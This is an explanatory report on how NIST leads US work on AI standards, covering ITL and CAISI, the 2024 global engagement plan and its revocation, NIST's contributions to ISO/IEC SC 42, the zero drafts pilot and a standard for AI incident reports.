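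NIST's newer statements suggest that the strategy has fallen out of use. In *United States Standards Strategy Released* (2026), NIST welcomed ANSI's new edition and called it "well aligned" with a strategy of NIST's own, but did not mention the government's 2023 strategy. Evans and Leaman did not mention the 2023 strategy either in June 2026, even when describing the centre it had promised.

NIST's own strategy, the *NIST Strategy for American Technology Leadership in the 21st Century*, dates from September 2025. One of its four priorities is to "bolster American leadership in standards". Under that priority, NIST promises to keep supporting industry-led, voluntary standards and to accelerate American leadership in international standards for emerging technologies, the development and adoption of science-based standards that promote American trade, strategic participation in international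 standards bodies, and policy coordination across the government. The passage has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, and does not mention AI, although AI is one of the four fields in which NIST plans to concentrate its investment.

Most of this would have fitted easily into the 2023 strategy. The main omissions are cooperation with allies, help for emerging economies and broader representation, which made up most of the fourth objective. Clean energy and carbon capture are also gone from the list of technologies. The purpose is also more openly national. In 2023 the White House wanted American companies to do well in a system that chose ideas on technical merit. The 2025 National Security Strategy, which Evans and Leaman quoted, aims for American technology and "U.S. standards" to "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

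NIST's strategy commits only NIST. Other agencies still have to follow the 1995 Act and Circular A-119, but neither specifies which technologies an agency should prioritize.

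## Who leads AI standards work at NIST, and what did the 2024 plan change?

In July 2024, NIST published a plan that set the government's priorities for AI standards work. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), not SCO, led the writing of the plan and leads most of the agency's work on AI standards. ITL still uses the plan's ranking of topics. There is much less evidence that other agencies followed its suggestions, and President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the plan less than six months after it was published.

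### How ITL's work connects to SCO

ITL has had a formal coordinating role since about 2021. NIST told Congress that a federal subcommittee had chosen Elham Tabassi, ITL's chief of staff, as the government's AI standards coordinator. Through this role, NIST collects information on agencies' priorities, looks for gaps in standards and recommends where the government should take part.

As part of its job of coordinating federal work on AI standards, NIST set up the AI Standards Coordination Working Group in April 2021 so that agencies could share their priorities and positions. The group belongs to ICSP, the interagency committee that an SCO employee was chairing in April 2025, so ITL coordinates this work through a committee in SCO's field. In its March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, ITL cited the group's charter as the basis for its coordinating role.

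Under that charter, ICSP's chair names the co-chairs and NIST provides the secretariat. The co-chairs on NIST's list for fiscal year 2023 came from NIST, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The group must meet at least three times a year and can make recommendations to ICSP. Its members share government positions on draft standards "where possible and practical" and work by consensus, so the group can't impose a position on an agency that disagrees. ICSP can dissolve the group, and the charter expires after three years unless ICSP renews it.

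An agency's Standards Executive or alternate must approve anyone who joins from that agency, which may keep out experts from agencies where both posts are vacant.

The group's new name refers to "Super Intelligence", but its subject is the same. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NIST updated the charter on 18 November. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applies it to AI in general. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

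### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly tests AI models, despite its name. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Burkhardt told NIST's advisory committee that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was turning the institute into CAISI and that it would stay within NIST. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

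The March 2026 slides show how NIST divides the work:

| | ITL | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, and leading on standards | Evaluating AI systems for national security |
| Typical work | Test methods, guidance on managing risk, contributions to standards | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks; assessments of foreign models |
| Relations with industry | Takes comments from companies and works with them in standards bodies | Makes voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release |

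The two overlap. SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, reported that the Commerce Department also wanted CAISI to work with ITL to help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI writes guidance too. In November 2026 it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much access to an AI system improves what people can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The draft is government guidance, not a standard, because no standards body has agreed to it, but it could provide material for a standard.

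CAISI is small and has had trouble keeping a director. The government fired one within days of hiring them in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said in the same story, from the Associated Press, that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Congress had already asked why the centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. If CAISI keeps its results private, standards committees will have less evidence about which tests work.

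### What the 2024 plan contained

Section 11(b) of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to prepare a plan for promoting and developing AI standards internationally. NIST published the plan, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, in 2024, with ITL's AI Innovation Lab as the contact. The order required the plan to follow the 2023 strategy and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. NIST addressed most of the plan's recommendations to companies, academics and civil society as well as to the government.

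The plan has four desired outcomes. NIST wanted AI standards to be scientifically sound and easy to adopt, to reflect the needs of people around the world, and to come from an open process based on consensus. It also hoped that working on standards would strengthen relationships between countries. The plan warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even "technically incoherent". Most standards are voluntary, so organisations can ignore a bad one.

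To decide which topics should come first, NIST used four criteria:

- There is a clear and widely recognised need for an international standard.
- Global involvement would make the standard quicker, better, more relevant or more widely used.
- Having the standard soon would make it much more useful, for instance because other standards depend on it.
- The necessary science exists, or researchers can strengthen it.

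| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standards | Terminology; testing and measurement; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency about systems and data; training data; incident response and recovery |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Resource consumption of AI models; conformity assessment; datasets for testing |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; how people and AI systems work together; hardware performance and resource use |

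NIST applied the criteria qualitatively and published no scores, so outsiders can't check why one topic ranked above another. "Ready" is a generous label, since it means only that at least one part of the topic had a good scientific basis. Within the topic of digital content's origins, NIST thought that recording a file's history in its metadata might be mature enough for a standard, but that watermarking and detecting AI-generated content needed more study.

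Testing, probably the most important topic for safety, was only partly ready for standards. NIST thought there was a good basis for standards on testing for bias, but was less sure about red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave) and about how best to test for safety risks. It acknowledged that standards for managing risk matter more while such tests are missing. But those standards mostly cover an organisation's procedures, so a company could follow them well and still not know how dangerous its model is.

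Conformity assessment, the specialty of SCO's two most recent permanent directors, ranked lower in the 2024 plan because a certifier first needs a standard to certify against. Work had already begun on assessing conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

The recommended activities fall into three groups, and NIST suggested lead agencies for the government's share of each. These are some of the main ones:

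| Group | Examples of federal actions | Suggested agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standards work and research | Give staff time and money for standards projects | NIST, DHS, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| | Direct research to the priority topics | NSF, NIST, National Institutes of Health; Departments of Energy, Defense, and Health and Human Services |
| Wider participation | Teach federal staff about standards work | NIST |
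| | Use foreign aid to help people in partner countries take part | State Department, USAID, Trade and Development Agency, International Trade Administration |
| Global alignment | Agree shared principles for AI standards with allies | State and Commerce Departments |
| | Include standards in talks with other countries on AI policy and research | State Department, NSF, International Trade Administration |

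NIST and DHS were also to use the AI Standards Coordination Working Group to share agencies' priorities. Like the plan, the table treats NIST as a single agency, so it isn't clear which tasks were for ITL and which for SCO. Training federal staff would normally be SCO's job. None of the actions has a budget or its own deadline. The White House's roadmap for the 2023 strategy, which came out on the same day as the plan, has the same weakness.

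### Comments on the draft

NIST published a draft of the plan in April 2024 and received 57 comments. Companies and trade associations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mastercard, sent more than half of those on NIST's public list. The list also includes privacy groups, the RAND Corporation and a joint submission from Tennessee's attorney general and 13 other states.

ANSI (2024) liked the emphasis on open processes and consensus. It asked the government to keep prioritizing standards that apply across many industries, and pointed to the work of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that writes many of the main AI standards. It also offered to connect NIST with American bodies working on industry-specific standards.

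Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, supported the plan's overall vision but wanted NIST to put more emphasis on America's collaborative way of making standards. It asked for stricter standards for the riskiest uses of AI. It also wanted standards to be developed quickly, but not before the science could support them. Those two aims can conflict, particularly in testing, where the need is urgent and many methods are immature.

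The campaign group Control AI and the company Conjecture, both concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, submitted comments on 2 June 2024. The comments' effect is unclear. None of the final plan's 14 topics is specifically about people losing control of AI systems, although tests for safety risks would come under the measurement topic.

NIST said that it revised the draft in response to the comments and a discussion with its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, but did not say which suggestions it had accepted. It may have removed a passage about other countries. According to Business Roundtable, the draft noted that both friends and adversaries of the United States use slow, "top-down" approaches to standards, but the main sections of the final plan have no such passage. Testing and the origins of digital content, the two topics that ANSI quoted from the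 draft as ready for standards, are still listed as ready in the final plan.

### The revocation and the reissue

NIST promised to report to the President within 180 days, by 22 January 2025, on what the government had done under the plan. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day in office. NIST then no longer had to deliver the report, and there is no public sign that it did.

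According to NIST's original catalogue entry for *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024), there would also be an implementation plan covering agencies' actions over the same 180 days. That plan does not seem to have appeared either, so it is hard to tell how many of the federal actions went ahead. At least one suggested agency, USAID, can no longer do its part because the administration closed it in 2025.

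NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 with what it called "minor editorial updates". The catalogue entry for the new version, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts' *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2025), no longer lists Tabassi as an author. The original abstract was mostly about the executive order and also cited the 2023 strategy. The new abstract mentions neither and instead describes how NIST consulted the public. It still credits USAID, and the keywords still include "diverse multistakeholder engagement".

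"Minor" is probably fair for standards experts, since ITL was presenting essentially the same three tiers in March 2026. The loss was larger for the rest of the government, because without the presidential order the plan was just a NIST publication with suggestions for other agencies.

The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan has more than 90 policy actions, of which NIST leads 31 and supports 15. Under one action, the State and Commerce Departments are to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

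The 2024 plan also encouraged standards diplomacy, but NIST argued there that other countries will adopt a standard only if they see it as neutral between nations. American experts could advocate forcefully and still produce a neutral standard if they win the argument on technical grounds. That will be harder if other delegations think the aim is to promote American values.

### NIST's work in SC 42

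By March 2026 NIST was contributing to 14 projects or series of standards in SC 42 and its joint working groups, and to one on AI security in a related committee. NIST first collects views from companies and others, then forms its own position and presents it in the standards body. Several of the projects match topics in the 2024 plan:

| Topic | Ranking in 2024 | NIST contribution by March 2026 |
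|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Ready | Generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Testing | Ready in part | ISO/IEC 42119 series, including two parts on red-teaming |
| Incident response | Ready | ISO/IEC 25870, a data format for incident reports |
| Conformity assessment | More scientific work | ISO/IEC 42007, on conformity assessment schemes |
| How people and AI systems work together | Foundational work | ISO/IEC 25589, a framework for human–machine teaming |

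The last two projects, and the parts on red-teaming, cover topics NIST had considered immature less than two years earlier. The science may have improved since, or a general framework may need less science than a precise test. But an international committee doesn't have to follow NIST's ranking, and once a project has begun, NIST can do more to improve the text by joining than by waiting. In the March 2026 slides, ITL also asks American experts to help form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work", so it evidently thinks some proposals are going ahead without a good basis.

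### The zero drafts pilot

In March 2025 NIST began trying to influence standards before committees started writing them. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) describes the "zero drafts" as preliminary texts, as thorough as possible, that NIST would write with public input and then submit to standards bodies. Dunietz explained in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people had told NIST that AI standards were urgent and needed a much wider range of experts. Consulting more people usually slows a committee down, so NIST hoped to do much of the consulting first and help the committee agree more quickly.

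For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it after more comments. It accepts views by email and at listening sessions that other organisations host. It also consults the AI Standards Coordination Working Group and the NIST AI Consortium, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The standards body that receives the final text can change or reject it.

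NIST offered four topics, all from the "ready" tier of the 2024 plan, and chose two. One is public documentation for AI models and datasets, including lists of the information that developers should or could provide. The other is a general framework for testing and evaluating AI. The framework will not focus on particular test methods, which avoids the least mature part of the subject but limits its use to someone deciding which test to run. NIST set aside terminology for AI system designs and measures against the risks of AI-generated content, and may return to them if it extends the pilot.

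The documentation draft came out in July 2026 (Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, 2026), and NIST took comments until 16 September. NIST has said that the next version may be final and that it then plans to submit the text to a standards body (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026). By early December, there was no sign that NIST had submitted it. For the testing framework, NIST had released a detailed outline but apparently no full draft.

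It is not yet clear that the pilot saves time, because the first draft took about 16 months and the formal process has not begun. The preparation may prove worthwhile if a committee then approves the text much faster than usual, but if members reopen every question, NIST will have added a stage without saving time.

### From the 2024 plan to a committee: incident reports

AI incident reporting is a good example of how a priority can become a standard. In 2024 NIST ranked plans for incident response and recovery as ready for standardisation, because some organisations already had such plans and cybersecurity offered useful experience. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, had also worked on defining an AI incident. NIST thought more work might be needed on how to handle different kinds of incident.

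By March 2026 NIST was editor of ISO/IEC 25870, which SC 42's working group on foundational standards is writing. The standard sets out a data schema, a common structure for the information in a report. A shared format makes different companies' reports easier to compare, so a researcher is more likely to notice when they describe similar failures. As editor, NIST prepares the text and incorporates the changes that the group agrees on. This gives NIST a good deal of influence over the wording, but other countries' experts still have to accept the text.

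NIST has not said that the 2024 ranking led to this project. The international standard that ITL is helping to write covers only part of the original topic, because it deals with reporting incidents and not with responding to them. In autumn 2026 CAISI published key practices for developers on incident readiness and response during AI training and evaluation (NIST). Neither document by itself requires a company to report anything.
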